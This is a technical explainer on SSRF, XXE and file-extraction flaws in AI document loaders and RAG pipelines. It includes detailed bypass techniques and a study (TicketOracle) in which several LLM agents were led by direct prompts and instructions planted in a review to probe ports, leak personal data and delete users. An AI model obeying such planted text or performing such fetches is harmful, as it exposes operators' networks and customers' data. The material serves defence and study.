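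Some checks never look up the host name, so an attacker can bypass them without changing the DNS answer. Before version 1.6.58, another praisonaiagents tool refused internal IP addresses but accepted ordinary host names without resolving them, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-55526*. An attacker needed only a DNS record that permanently pointed to an internal address. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3535*, the function's description said that it caught host names that resolve to internal targets. A developer who read only that description would have thought the tool safe.

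An allowlist of host names has this problem too. If someone gains control of the DNS records for docs.example.com, they can point the name to 10.0.0.8, and a crawler that compares only names will approve it. So the crawler has to check the IP address even for a host the operator trusts. HTTPS gives some protection because the staff wiki normally can't present a valid certificate for docs.example.com, so the client will close the connection. But this doesn't help if the crawler also accepts plain HTTP, which the metadata endpoint uses.

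### Why a browser needs its own check

Playwright lets a program control a real browser. Loaders use it for pages whose text appears only after scripts have run, since an ordinary HTTP client may get an almost empty page. Open WebUI's Playwright loader is optional, so its flaws do not affect operators who keep the default loader.

An ordinary HTTP client requests one URL and may follow redirects. A browser also automatically loads images and frames, runs scripts that make further requests, and looks up host names. A check in the loader's Python code covers none of this unless the programmer routes the browser's traffic through it.

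The first flaw (CVE-2026-54018) was that Open WebUI checked the submitted URL and then gave it to the browser, which followed redirects to internal addresses. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2743* (2026) recommends a handler, a function that Playwright runs before a request goes out, and states that it would check all requests, including redirects. This is doubtful, because Playwright runs such a handler only for the first URL when the reply is a redirect. A handler can also change where a request goes, but that change doesn't carry over to redirects either, according to Playwright's *Route* documentation.

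Version 0.9.6 introduced a handler that checked only the request for the main page and allowed all others. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3653* (2026), an attacker could therefore submit a harmless-looking page whose scripts requested internal addresses. The loader returned the finished page to the user, including anything the scripts had added.

How much an attacker could read this way is less certain. Browsers normally prevent a script on one site from reading another site's replies unless the other site permits it, and an internal service would rarely do so. The reported test doesn't resolve this, because the researcher called the handler with stand-in objects instead of running a real browser. The requests would still have gone out even if the script couldn't read the replies. DNS rebinding gets around the browser's restriction by making the attacker's page and the internal service share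 a host name, so the browser treats them as one site.

In version 0.11.0, the handler checks every request, fetches the page or file with automatic redirects off, checks each redirect, and passes the result to the browser. Requests by service workers (scripts that a site can leave running in the background) and WebSockets (lasting two-way connections) had never reached the handler. Open WebUI now blocks both.

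That still left the browser's DNS lookups unprotected. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-87996* explains that Python looked up the name to check it, the browser looked it up again to connect, and Playwright has no way to make the browser use the address Python checked. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87996* (2026) lists versions from 0.9.6 until 0.11.1 as affected. In the final fix, Open WebUI's own protected HTTP client fetches everything and passes only the downloaded data to the browser. The browser still runs the page's scripts, but it no longer determines which machine is contacted.

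### Addresses that a blocklist misses

A check can also run at the right time but return the wrong result. Open WebUI's check for private IPv6 addresses never worked. Corgea's *Open WebUI has a full SSRF Vulnerability in the RAG Web Search* explains that the code called a library function with an option that the function did not support for IPv6. The function returned an error object, which Python treats as false in a condition, so the code treated every IPv6 address as "not private" and let it through. A single test with the IPv6 loopback address would have exposed the error.

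According to Corgea, Dor Konis, a researcher at GE Vernova, reported this flaw in September 2024. The December 2025 fix left it in place. *CVE-2026-45331* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists 0.9.0 as the fixed version. The entry dates from May 2026, twenty months after Konis's report.

The check also missed IPv4 addresses written inside IPv6 ones. An IPv6 address is long enough to hold a complete IPv4 address, and several standard formats embed one to connect the two systems. The simplest puts ::ffff: in front, so the staff wiki's address becomes ::ffff:10.0.0.8. A program that looks only for addresses beginning with 10 will miss it. Version 0.9.0 fixed this and added several reserved IPv4 ranges that the old code had left out.

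The developers then relied on a broader test of whether an address was globally routable, that is, in a range meant for the public internet. This test fails for NAT64, a method that lets machines with only IPv6 reach IPv4 servers. A NAT64 gateway takes an IPv6 address with a fixed prefix, extracts the IPv4 address at the end, and forwards the traffic there. Addresses with this prefix count as globally routable whatever IPv4 address they contain, even a private one.

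OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3645* (2026) describes a test of Open WebUI 0.10.2. The software blocked the metadata endpoint in its usual and ::ffff: forms and the loopback address in its usual form, but it accepted both addresses in NAT64 form and returned the content. The researcher simulated the NAT64 gateway, so the test shows that the filter failed but not that any particular company's network would have delivered the request. The attack does nothing on a network without NAT64, but OSV describes NAT64 as a common default in cloud networks that support IPv6.

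Some internal addresses look public even without such tricks. Microsoft's Azure cloud uses 168.63.129.16, an address from public address space, for communication between a customer's machine and the platform. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87999* (2026) reports that Open WebUI would fetch it and return the reply. Even a blocklist with every entry in IANA's register would miss this address, because the register records the intended use of address ranges, not how a cloud company uses one address. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-87999* says Open WebUI version 0.11.1 has an explicit list of forbidden ranges that operators can extend but not shorten.

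A blocklist can also fail because of how the program compares addresses with it. In the researcher's copy of Open WebUI's check, the code looks for each forbidden entry at the end of the complete URL. The list includes 100.100.100.200, the metadata endpoint that LangChain's blocklist had to name separately, but a URL with a page name after that address doesn't match. Python's test for private addresses doesn't cover the address's range, so such a URL would pass both tests.

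Finally, the address check and the client that fetches the page can read different hosts from the same URL. GCVE describes URLs with an unusual combination of punctuation, from which Open WebUI's parser extracted a public host and the Requests library extracted an internal one. PraisonAI had the same mismatch, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38305* (2026). Open WebUI 0.9.5 blocks the known trick by rejecting certain characters, but the check and the client still parse the URL separately and might parse another URL differently.

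### A procedure that checks what it contacts

These flaws call for one function that does both the checking and the fetching, so that nothing can change in between. In outline, it works like this:

```text
 1  redirects = 0
 2  parts = parse(url)
 3  if parts.scheme is neither "http" nor "https": refuse
 4  if an allowlist exists and lacks parts.host with parts.port: refuse
 5  addresses = resolve(parts.host)
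 6  if addresses is empty: refuse
 7  for each address in addresses:
 8      inner = the IPv4 address inside it, or else the address itself
 9      if inner is internal or on the blocklist: refuse
10  connection = connect(addresses[0], parts.port)
11  reply = request(connection, parts, follow_redirects = no)
12  if reply is not a redirect: return reply
13  redirects = redirects + 1
14  if redirects > 5: refuse
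15  url = join(url, reply.location)
16  go to line 2
```

The function parses each URL once and uses the same parts for the check and the request, so two parsers can't interpret the URL differently. Line 6 rejects a hostname if its lookup fails, which PraisonAI's notification feature does not do.

Lines 7 to 9 loop over every address because a name can have several, and an HTTP client may use any of them. The check in praisonaiagents used a Python function that returns a single IPv4 address. If a name had a public IPv4 address and an internal IPv6 one, the check would have tested only the public one. Line 8 has to recognise all the standard formats for embedding an IPv4 address in an IPv6 one, including NAT64.

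Line 10 prevents DNS rebinding by connecting to an address from the checked list without looking up the host name again. The request must still carry the original host name because many websites can share one IP address and the client needs the name to verify the site's certificate. Programmers sometimes put the IP address in the URL instead, find that HTTPS stops working, and turn off certificate checks, which is also insecure.

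Lines 11 to 16 treat a redirect as a new URL that must pass every test. Line 15 joins the Location header to the current URL because the header may contain only a path, such as /login. The limit of five is arbitrary, but without some limit, two pages that redirect to each other could keep the crawler looping forever.

If the request carries a password or access token, the function should drop it when a redirect leads to another host. It also has to restrict where it sends the token when there is no redirect. Open WebUI's profile-picture function attached the user's access token to its request, and under DNS rebinding the internal server would have received it.

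### What can still go wrong

Line 4 is inside the loop so that the crawler checks every redirect against the allowlist. Many websites have an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address its link contains. Suppose docs.example.com has one for links that leave the manual. An attacker posts a link that starts at docs.example.com and forwards to tips.example.net. If the crawler checks the allowlist only once, before the loop, it approves the link and follows the redirect. The blocklist doesn't help, because tips.example.net is an ordinary public site. The crawler then stores the attacker's text as if it came from the manual.

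LangChain's fix for CVE-2026-27795 may leave this possibility open. According to Docker Scout, the fix checks each redirect for unsafe addresses, but the description doesn't mention comparing the new host with the site where the crawl began. Repeating the host test, as line 4 does, prevents the attack but also rejects harmless redirects, such as one from docs.example.com to www.example.com, until the operator adds the second host to the list.

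The procedure still allows a redirect to any page on an approved host, including another client's manual. It also doesn't block a company's internal service that has a public IP address but accepts connections only from the company's network, so the operator has to add such addresses to the blocklist by hand.

If the crawler sends its traffic through a proxy, a server that makes requests on its behalf, the proxy may do its own DNS lookup. Line 10 then controls only the connection to the proxy, so the proxy has to check the address.

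The procedure also protects only the code that uses it. Corgea lists a related advisory for Open WebUI's image generation, where the developers had left out the call to validate_url. Open WebUI also lets administrators connect it to image-generation servers on the internal network, so those requests have to skip the protected client. A network rule that blocks the crawler from internal servers would also cover code that a programmer forgot to protect.

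## What can a file make a document loader fetch or misread?

After safely fetching a file, a loader usually uses a parser, a library that reads one kind of file, to turn it into text. Some parsers also open addresses they find inside the file. A loader can therefore be exposed even if the programmer sends every page request through one protected function, because the parser makes its own requests without calling that function.

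Suppose the help-desk crawler also loads the files attached to the manual's pages. Technical writers attach installation guides and price lists, and customers attach files to their comments.

### How an XML file can pull in another file

Sitemaps and many document formats use XML, a markup language in which an author can define an entity, a short name for longer text such as a company's full legal name. An external entity stands for the contents of another file or web page, so its definition contains a path or a URL. Authors can use external entities to keep each chapter of a long book in its own file. They are dangerous when a stranger writes the XML, because the stranger chooses the path or URL. Security researchers call this attack XML external entity injection (XXE).

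LangChain's EverNoteLoader, which reads notes exported from the note-taking application Evernote, allowed this attack until 2025 (CVE-2025-6984). OSV's *Langchain Community Vulnerable to XML External Entity (XXE) Attacks* (2025) traces the flaw to a parsing function that the loader called without disabling external entities. If the help-desk crawler used this loader, an attack would go as follows:

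1. The attacker writes a notes file. A declaration at the top gives a name to the path of a file on the crawler's own disk.
2. The attacker uses that name in the text of a note and attaches the notes file to a comment.
3. The crawler downloads the attachment from docs.example.com, an approved host, and passes it to the parser.
4. The parser reaches the name, opens the file on the disk with the crawler's permissions, and puts its contents into the note.
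5. The loader saves the note, including the stolen text, in the document store.
6. The attacker asks the assistant what the note says.

OSV's example target is /etc/passwd, the file where Linux lists its user accounts. An allowlist of hosts or a blocklist of internal addresses would not stop a loader from reading it, because opening a local file involves no DNS lookup or network connection to check or block.

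OSV mentions only local files, probably because lxml, the library that contains the parsing function, does not fetch entities over the network by default. If a parser does fetch them, an attacker can commit server-side request forgery by putting a URL in the declaration. The general definition quoted in VulDB's *langchain-ai LangChain up to 0.3.63 EverNoteLoader etree.iterparse xml external entity reference* covers both local files and URLs.

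The fix is in version 0.3.27 of the langchain-community package. VulDB and Wiz's *CVE-2025-6984* list the vulnerable version as 0.3.63, which is probably the version number of a different LangChain package. An operator who applied that number to langchain-community would wrongly think 0.3.27 was still vulnerable.

The Evernote loader is probably a small risk by itself, because few companies load strangers' Evernote notes. But Word and Excel files consist largely of XML, and PDFs can contain it too.

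### Parsers that many pipelines share

Apache Tika is an open-source toolkit that extracts text from almost any type of file. Search indexes, compliance tools and document ingestion pipelines use it widely, according to Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika*. Its PDF parser also reads XFA, an XML format for interactive forms in PDFs. An attacker could put external entities in such a form, which BeyondMachines notes could trigger requests to internal and outside servers. The attacker could reach the help-desk crawler this way through a customer's PDF attachment.

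Tika's developers patched the flaw in August 2025 as CVE-2025-54988, which listed the PDF module as affected. In December, Tim Allison, one of Tika's maintainers, issued a second notice for the same flaw, *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025). He explained that an attack enters through the PDF module, but the mistake and its fix were in Tika's core. Anyone who had upgraded only the PDF module was still vulnerable and needed version 3.2.2 of the core. The first notice had also omitted Tika's 1.x releases, where the PDF parser is in a different package.

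Official records class the Tika and LangChain flaws as the same weakness, but their severity scores differ. On CVSS, the usual scale from 0 to 10, Wiz lists LangChain's flaw at 7.5, while OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) lists Tika's at 9.8 and BeyondMachines gives it 10.0. LangChain's score is based only on the exposure of confidential data. Tika's 9.8 is also based on serious damage to data and to the service, though Allison's notice describes neither.

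Attackers have already exploited Pandoc, a document converter, in this way. When Pandoc processed an HTML file containing an iframe, it fetched the page that the iframe displays (CVE-2025-51591). The cloud security company Wiz looked for programs that rarely contact Amazon's metadata endpoint but had started to. Wiz's *IMDS Abused* describes how this search led to a previously unknown flaw that attackers were exploiting in a popular web service. The flaw came from insecure use of Pandoc, according to the researchers' account in CRN's *Hackers Target AWS IMDS And EC2 To Steal Credentials*.

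Avoiding browser-based loaders does not remove this risk, because Pandoc also loads iframes when a loader gives it HTML. Pandoc's *A note on security* warns that several input formats also let an author include local files in the output, and it recommends the `--sandbox` option, which the operator has to switch on, for untrusted input. A later version of the note recommends the same option against iframes.

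### Converters that accept any address

Some converters take an address instead of a file. Microsoft's MarkItDown converts files to Markdown, a simple text format. Language models can use it through a server built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The project's description, reproduced in Socket's *markitdown-mcp*, lists one tool, which accepts any address beginning with http:, https:, file: or data:. A file: address points to a file on the server's own disk.

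BlueRock, a security company, reported that a caller can choose any address to fetch. On an Amazon machine with the older metadata service, a caller can request the metadata endpoint and get the machine's credentials back as converted text. The Hacker News adds that BlueRock analysed more than 7,000 MCP servers and found that over 36.7% of them, or about 2,600, were likely to be exposed to similar flaws. This figure is an estimate of exposure, not a count of successful attacks. A server that fetches any address is dangerous only if an untrusted person can influence the address and the server can reach something valuable.

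Microsoft did not accept that its tool had a serious flaw. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* quotes a spokesperson who said that a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way it was not designed for. OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* showed that another program on the same machine could use the server to read local files. Microsoft called this behaviour "working as designed" and pointed out that the server has only the permissions of the user who starts it and by default accepts connections only from the same machine.

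This seems fair for a developer who runs the tool on a laptop and picks the files personally. OX Security calls its finding privilege escalation, but a malicious program with the same user's permissions could read the files itself. The program gains something only if the server can read files that the program can't, for example on a shared machine.

Microsoft's reply is much weaker when a language model picks the address. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) describes a similar converter, Markdownify. Text that an assistant reads can lead the assistant to call Markdownify with an address the attacker chose, even if no user deliberately misuses anything.

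BlueRock's finding led to advice to use the newer metadata service, block private IP addresses and keep an allowlist. The first two measures do nothing about file: addresses. MarkItDown's documentation has a more useful suggestion, reproduced in Gitpedia's *Markitdown*, to call the narrowest conversion function that will do the job. One of these functions, convert_stream, takes data that the program has already loaded. The help-desk crawler could fetch each attachment with its protected function and pass only the contents to MarkItDown, which would then never receive an address from outside. Any addresses inside the file would still be a problem for the parser.

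The same kind of flaw turned up in September 2026 in unstructured, a widely used library that prepares files for language models (CVE-2026-71428). CraftedSignal (2026) advises upgrading to version 0.24.0 or, if that isn't possible, blocking four ranges of IPv4 addresses and the metadata endpoint. This blocklist would leave open most of the gaps that Open WebUI's developers spent months closing, because it has no IPv6 addresses and the advice does not mention redirects.

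PrivateGPT, an application for asking questions about one's own documents, has let attackers choose the source it loads from at least three times. In version 0.2.0, an attacker could make the upload function ingest a file from the server's disk. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-3403*, the attacker could then get the contents by searching the documents or asking the AI. In version 0.5.0, an attacker could use the upload request's "path" parameter to make the server send requests into the local network, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-5186 Detail*.

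The third flaw, CVE-2026-116000, became public on October 25, 2026. The entry *PrivateGPT* in Pentest-Tools.com's catalogue lists it as server-side request forgery through "UriArtifact", but its description and severity fields are empty. The name suggests that PrivateGPT accepts a URI as the source of a document and fetches it without an adequate check. The entry does not show whether PrivateGPT also accepts file: addresses, which would matter a great deal.

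### What a reviewer sees and what the model reads

A file can also do harm without making the loader fetch anything. The language model gets text that a program called an extractor took from the file, and this text can differ from what a person sees when reviewing the document in Word, Excel or a PDF viewer.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget spreadsheet that stores a total of 1,000,000. The cell uses an ordinary Excel number format that shows figures in thousands, so a reviewer sees $1,000. Most extractors ignore the format and return 1,000,000, so the model reports a budget a thousand times larger than the one the reviewer approved.

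Such differences are common because an Office file is a ZIP archive of many XML files. A cell's value can be in one file and its format in another, and a Word document's footers are stored separately from its main text. An extractor's output depends on which of these files it reads, whether it applies the display rules, and how it orders text scattered across a slide.

Li tested ten open-source extractors: MarkItDown, unstructured, Tika, Docling, python-docx, python-pptx, docx2python, openpyxl, pandas and calamine. He placed a unique string in each location that could hold text, ran the extractors and searched their output for the strings. In 19 kinds of location, at least one extractor returned text that Office normally hides, and in another 12, at least one dropped text that Office shows.

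PowerPoint extractors mostly return too much text. MarkItDown extracted nine kinds of invisible text, including speaker notes, hidden slides and text beyond the slide's edge. The main problem with Word extractors is missing text. Both python-docx and unstructured omitted headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Of the seven extractors that read spreadsheets, only Tika applied the number format in the budget example.

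A PDF can show a reader one text and give an extractor another. The file stores codes for characters, and the font determines which shape each code draws on the page. A separate table, meant for searching and copying, determines which letter an extractor reads. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, show that an attacker can change only this table, so that the page displays an R and the extractor returns an A. Another feature, intended for accessibility, lets the page display "SAFE" while the extractor returns "FRAUD". A filter for hidden text detects neither trick, because all the text is visible. Liu and Ming built 25 such discrepancies and tested them on seven commercial AI services. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them.

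### How often the models were misled

Li then built five Office attacks and tried them on eight products in October 2026. Four were chat assistants (Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini), and four were coding agents, which choose their own tools for opening a file (Claude Code, Codex, Google's Antigravity and GitHub's Copilot CLI). None of the files contained instructions to the model. An attack counted as successful if the answer adopted the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

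| What the attacker manipulates | What a person sees | What common extractors return | Chat assistants misled | Coding agents misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | No security certification | A claim of certification | 30 of 40 trials | 22 of 40 |
| Text outside the main body | A limit of 80 psi in the footer | No limit | 16 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
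| Position of text boxes | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 35 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Hidden part of a word | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 29 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of 400 trials. They worked against Gemini in every trial, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot in 80% each, and ChatGPT in 40%. Among the coding agents, they worked against Copilot CLI in 86% of trials, Codex in 82%, Claude Code in 24%, and Antigravity in 22%. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the file and looked at its parts instead of relying on an extractor's text.

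The percentages come from a handful of documents that Li submitted repeatedly, so they are weak evidence of how often a new malicious file would work. The comparison between assistants and agents is also somewhat inexact, because the assistants were asked only to summarise the file, while the agents received a task suited to each document, such as finding the total due on an invoice.

A more controlled experiment supports Li's view that extraction causes the errors. For every attack except the one with text boxes, he gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text and asked a neutral question. All three models gave the false answer in every trial with MarkItDown's output, and the right answer in every trial with text from a clean version of the document. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the extractor had inflated those too, so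 the items still added up to the total.

A better model can help if it can view the original document. In the document application Notion, the models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from the extracted text, and all five attacks succeeded. Grok-4.6-xhigh also used a vision model to read an image of the document, and none of the five succeeded.

The help-desk assistant cannot do this, because its model receives passages from the store without the file they came from. The controlled experiment is therefore a better guide to a typical RAG system than the results for Claude Code or Grok.

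### Why approved sources are not enough

An allowlist restricts where files come from, but these attacks depend on what the files contain. If docs.example.com is on the list, the crawler can also load anything that writers and customers attach to its pages. A company could have an employee open each attachment before the crawler loads it, but the employee would check the page as displayed on screen, while the crawler would store the text produced by the extractor. In Li's attacks, the file looks entirely normal to the employee.

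A loader can misread a file even when its source is not malicious. Li examined 2,229 real Office files from public collections and found number formats that materially change a value in 7% of the spreadsheets. If one of the company's own writers attaches a price list formatted to show prices in thousands of dollars, the assistant may quote prices a thousand times too high.

The crawler also can't just reject files with suspicious features. In Li's sample, 71% of presentations had speaker notes, 56% of Word documents had a footer and 7% had hidden text, so a filter that rejected all of these would discard most of the documents it was supposed to protect.

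A loader can instead turn each page into an image and have a vision model read it, but Li estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much as text extraction. Cost may explain why one commercial service that Liu and Ming observed seemed to read short PDFs as images but switch to extracted text for longer ones. The switch brought the hidden discrepancies back.

Li's proposed defence, Prism, uses images only when the Office standard doesn't settle how a document should be read. The standard determines whether text is hidden, how a number appears and which footer belongs to a page, so Prism works these out from the file. This takes about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for MarkItDown. The standard does not define the order in which a person reads the boxes on a slide. In such cases, Prism renders the page with two different programs, has a vision model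 read both images, and flags the passage if the two readings differ. This takes about 12 seconds, and almost every presentation needs it.

Prism recovered the correct reading in all five attacks and in 28 variants that Li made from four of them. An operator can also keep the existing extractor and use Prism only to check its output. In this mode it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, though some of those 5 did contain text that a viewer would not see.

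The fast part of Prism does not yet cover the content of PowerPoint slides or the text in Excel charts. Removing everything invisible also discards speaker notes and image descriptions, which are often worth having in a document store. And the standard does not define what is too small to read. In one of Li's tests, text half a point high got past both the fast part and a version of the slow part that read the page's text layer. He has not yet tried such text on the version that reads images.

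## What can an attacker gain, and how serious are these flaws?

An attacker who gets a loader to misread a price list can mislead the company's customers but learns nothing about its network. An attacker who controls where the loader sends its requests gains much more, because the replies come from machines the attacker cannot reach directly.

### From open ports to cloud credentials

When a program connects to an internal address, the outcome shows whether anything is running there. In April 2026 an attacker tried this on LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models that can read images. Its server fetched any image whose address a user put in a chat message. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the attacker requested images from the ports that the databases Redis and MySQL normally use. Neither database sends images or uses HTTP, but the error returned confirms that the port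 is open. A crawler reveals less, because its errors usually go to a log that outsiders can't read.

The attacker may also be able to read internal pages. Crawl4AI is an open-source crawler that prepares web pages for language models. MITRE's *Crawl4AI unauthenticated SSRF in Docker streaming crawl endpoint* (2026) describes how, before version 0.9.0, anyone who could connect to the crawler's server could submit an internal address and get the page back without logging in. An attacker who steers the help-desk crawler has to question the assistant instead to get the page's contents.

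Cloud credentials are usually more useful to an attacker than the contents of a page, because the attacker can use them from their own computer without the loader. Chainlit, a framework for building chatbots, had a flaw that let an attacker make the server request the cloud metadata endpoint and store the reply. The Hacker News reports that this worked on Amazon machines with the older metadata service, and that Chainlit fixed it in December 2025.

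The damage depends on what the machine has permission to do. Sysdig warns that servers for image-reading models typically have broad permissions, covering stored models, training data and often other cloud accounts. A crawler needs far fewer, perhaps only write access to the document store, but an attacker could still use that to plant false answers there. Stolen credentials also expire. With Crawl4AI, the attacker would have had them within seconds, but credentials that a crawler picks up at midnight may no longer work if the attacker gets them out of the assistant the next afternoon.

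Some requests can change or delete data. Loaders normally send GET requests, which should only read data under the rules of HTTP, but some internal tools will delete an account when a program opens the right address. A well-designed tool requires a different type of request for this, which most loaders can't send. For example, LMDeploy's function for cutting the connection between two servers working on the same model accepts only POST requests. The attacker in Sysdig's report had to call it directly, which was possible because it required no login.

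Finally, an attacker can exhaust the crawler's resources without reaching an internal address. A sitemap that listed itself could crash LangChain's loader. A malicious site can also generate new pages for as long as the crawler keeps requesting them. A depth limit helps little, because if every page has 100 new links, the third level has a million pages. The crawler would fetch, split and embed them until the disk or the budget ran out, so it also needs a limit on the total number of pages.

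### Why leaked text outlasts the flaw

A RAG system may save an internal reply and give it to people other than the attacker.

Suppose the help-desk crawler follows a redirect to the staff wiki and stores an on-call list that only people inside the company's network can read on the wiki. The document store has no record of this restriction, so anyone who can question the assistant may get the information. The assistant might give an engineer's private phone number to a customer who knows nothing about the attack and only asked how to get help outside office hours.

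The company installs a fixed version of the crawler on Thursday. The fix changes what the crawler fetches from then on, but it doesn't remove anything already in the store. If the nightly job rebuilds the store from scratch, the next crawl removes the list. If the job only adds new pages and replaces changed ones, the list stays, because no page of the manual replaces it.

Leaked passages can be hard to find by hand. Some loaders record the address they first requested, not the one they reached after a redirect, so the wiki's text might be filed under tips.example.net, and a search for documents from internal addresses would miss it. Saved chats and backups may hold more copies.

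Known flaws support parts of this scenario. In PrivateGPT, an attacker could make the server ingest one of its own files and then ask the AI for the contents. VulnCheck reports a similar leak in LangChain's SitemapLoader, although the loader's code seems to discard most of the response from an internal server. The claim that ingested text would remain after the flaw is fixed is inferred from how document stores work, not from a reported incident.

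Replacing leaked credentials is a simple remedy because it makes any copy useless, and Sysdig advises operators of exposed LMDeploy servers to do this as well as upgrade. But a company can't replace a customer's medical history or home address, so it has to find and delete every copy.

### The TicketOracle experiment

In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian measured how often an attacker could achieve some of these gains through a language model. They tested TicketOracle, their vulnerable ticket-selling assistant, whose only tool sends a GET request to any address the model supplies and returns the beginning of the reply. They published the results in August.

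They typed four attacks directly into the chat:

- **Port probing:** the model requests a port on its own server, and the attacker learns from the answer whether a service is running there.
- **Data leak:** the model fetches a list of users, with phone numbers and addresses, from the internal administration interface.
- **State change:** the model opens an internal address that deletes a user or an event, and reports the confirmation.
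- **Blind state change:** the request has the same kind of effect, but the server returns an empty page.

A fifth attack used instructions planted in a concert review, which the model read when an innocent customer asked what people thought of the concert. The attack was tested with and without an allowlist in the model's instructions. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind state change | Planted review, no allowlist | Planted review, allowlist in prompt |
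|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the allowlist, the direct attacks succeeded in 143 of 280 trials. The ordinary state change was arguably the most damaging of these attacks and succeeded most often, in 50 of 70 trials. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6.

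The table may understate how many requests the models sent. The researchers counted the blind attack as successful whenever the server's log contained the request. For every other attack, the model also had to repeat the result in its answer, so a model that deleted a user without mentioning it would count as having resisted.

With the allowlist, all the direct attacks failed on every model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain that the list catches unlisted addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them. But the list was only text in the prompt, and the model had to apply it because no code enforced it. The planted review contained a claim that someone had extended the list.

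With the allowlist, successful attacks rose from 6 to 10 on Llama 3.3 and fell from 5 to 0 on GPT-oss. The researchers conclude that the same protection blocked the attack on one model and amplified it on another. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because they also changed the attack. They added the false announcement to the review in the allowlist version, and the new text may simply have worked better on Llama. The numbers are also small. Even if the trials were independent and the attack's underlying success rate had not changed, a rise as large as Llama's would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The result does show that Llama fetched an unlisted address in all ten trials despite clear instructions to refuse.

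The trials were not independent, though, because the researchers ran each set of ten in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. Claude's refusals to probe ports, for example, began as long explanations and ended as little more than single words. A model that has already complied may likewise be more willing to comply again, so a score of 10 could be closer to one success than to ten independent ones.

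For the same reason, the scores of 0 are weaker evidence than they appear. If an attack works with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in ten trials is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 0.26. So even under the generous assumption of independence, a score of 0 is compatible with an attack that works one time in four. The researchers also did not try to optimise their prompts against the models that refused, as a determined attacker would.

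### One flaw with two scores

Companies often use CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first. GCVE (2024) lists two scores for CVE-2024-0243, a flaw in which LangChain's link crawler accepted lookalike hosts. Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, rated it 3.7 (low), while NVD rated it 8.1 (high).

A CVSS assessor answers eight questions, and a formula turns the answers into one subscore for how easy the attack is and another for how much damage it does. The total score is roughly their sum.

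| | Huntr | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker works from | The local machine | The network |
| Attack complexity | High | High |
| Privileges the attacker needs | High | None |
| Another person has to act | Yes | No |
| Damage reaches beyond the flawed component | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
| Damage to data | Low | High |
| Damage to availability | None | High |
| **Ease subscore** | 0.6 | 2.2 |
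| **Damage subscore** | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| **Total** | 3.7 | 8.1 |

The assessors agree on one answer out of eight. About two thirds of the gap comes from their views of the damage.

Neither set of answers fits a crawler very well. Huntr's assumption of a local attacker is hard to defend, since the attack consists of putting a link on a public web page. Huntr may have said the attacker needs high privileges because they have to control the content of that page, but anyone can add a link on a site with comments. NVD's answers on damage seem too pessimistic. The crawler could plausibly leak confidential pages, but it is much less clear how downloading an extra page would seriously damage data or stop a service. NVD also assumes that the damage stays within the crawler, although attackers usually use server-side request forgery to reach another machine. Whether another person has to act depends on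 whether the crawl runs as a nightly job or starts at a user's request.

The severity score for the SitemapLoader flaw, CVE-2026-72848, depends heavily on a few of these answers. VulnCheck's score of 8.6 assumes low attack complexity and a high loss of confidentiality. Both assessors of the link crawler flaw chose high complexity, though in both cases the attacker has to control something that the victim crawls. Changing only the complexity to high lowers the SitemapLoader score to 6.8. If the loader also discards most of the internal reply, as its source code suggests, a low loss of confidentiality is more accurate, and the score drops to 4.0.

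Scores for the other products show similar disagreements. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-53754* (2026) gives 7.5 for a flaw that let attackers reach internal services through Crawl4AI, while the streaming flaw in the same server has a score of 8.6. The two assessments differ only on whether the damage extends beyond Crawl4AI, which it does in both cases. For CrewAI, a framework for building teams of AI agents, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-2286* (2026) lists a score of 9.8. That score assumes serious damage to data and availability, but the only effect described is that an attacker can obtain content from internal and cloud services.

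The newer version of CVSS doesn't settle how serious these flaws are, because it lowers some ratings and raises others. VulnCheck's rating of the SitemapLoader flaw falls from 8.6 under version 3.1 to 7.7 under version 4.0. The rating of another Crawl4AI flaw rises from high to critical, according to the entry *CVE-2026-56266* (2026) on cvefeed.io.

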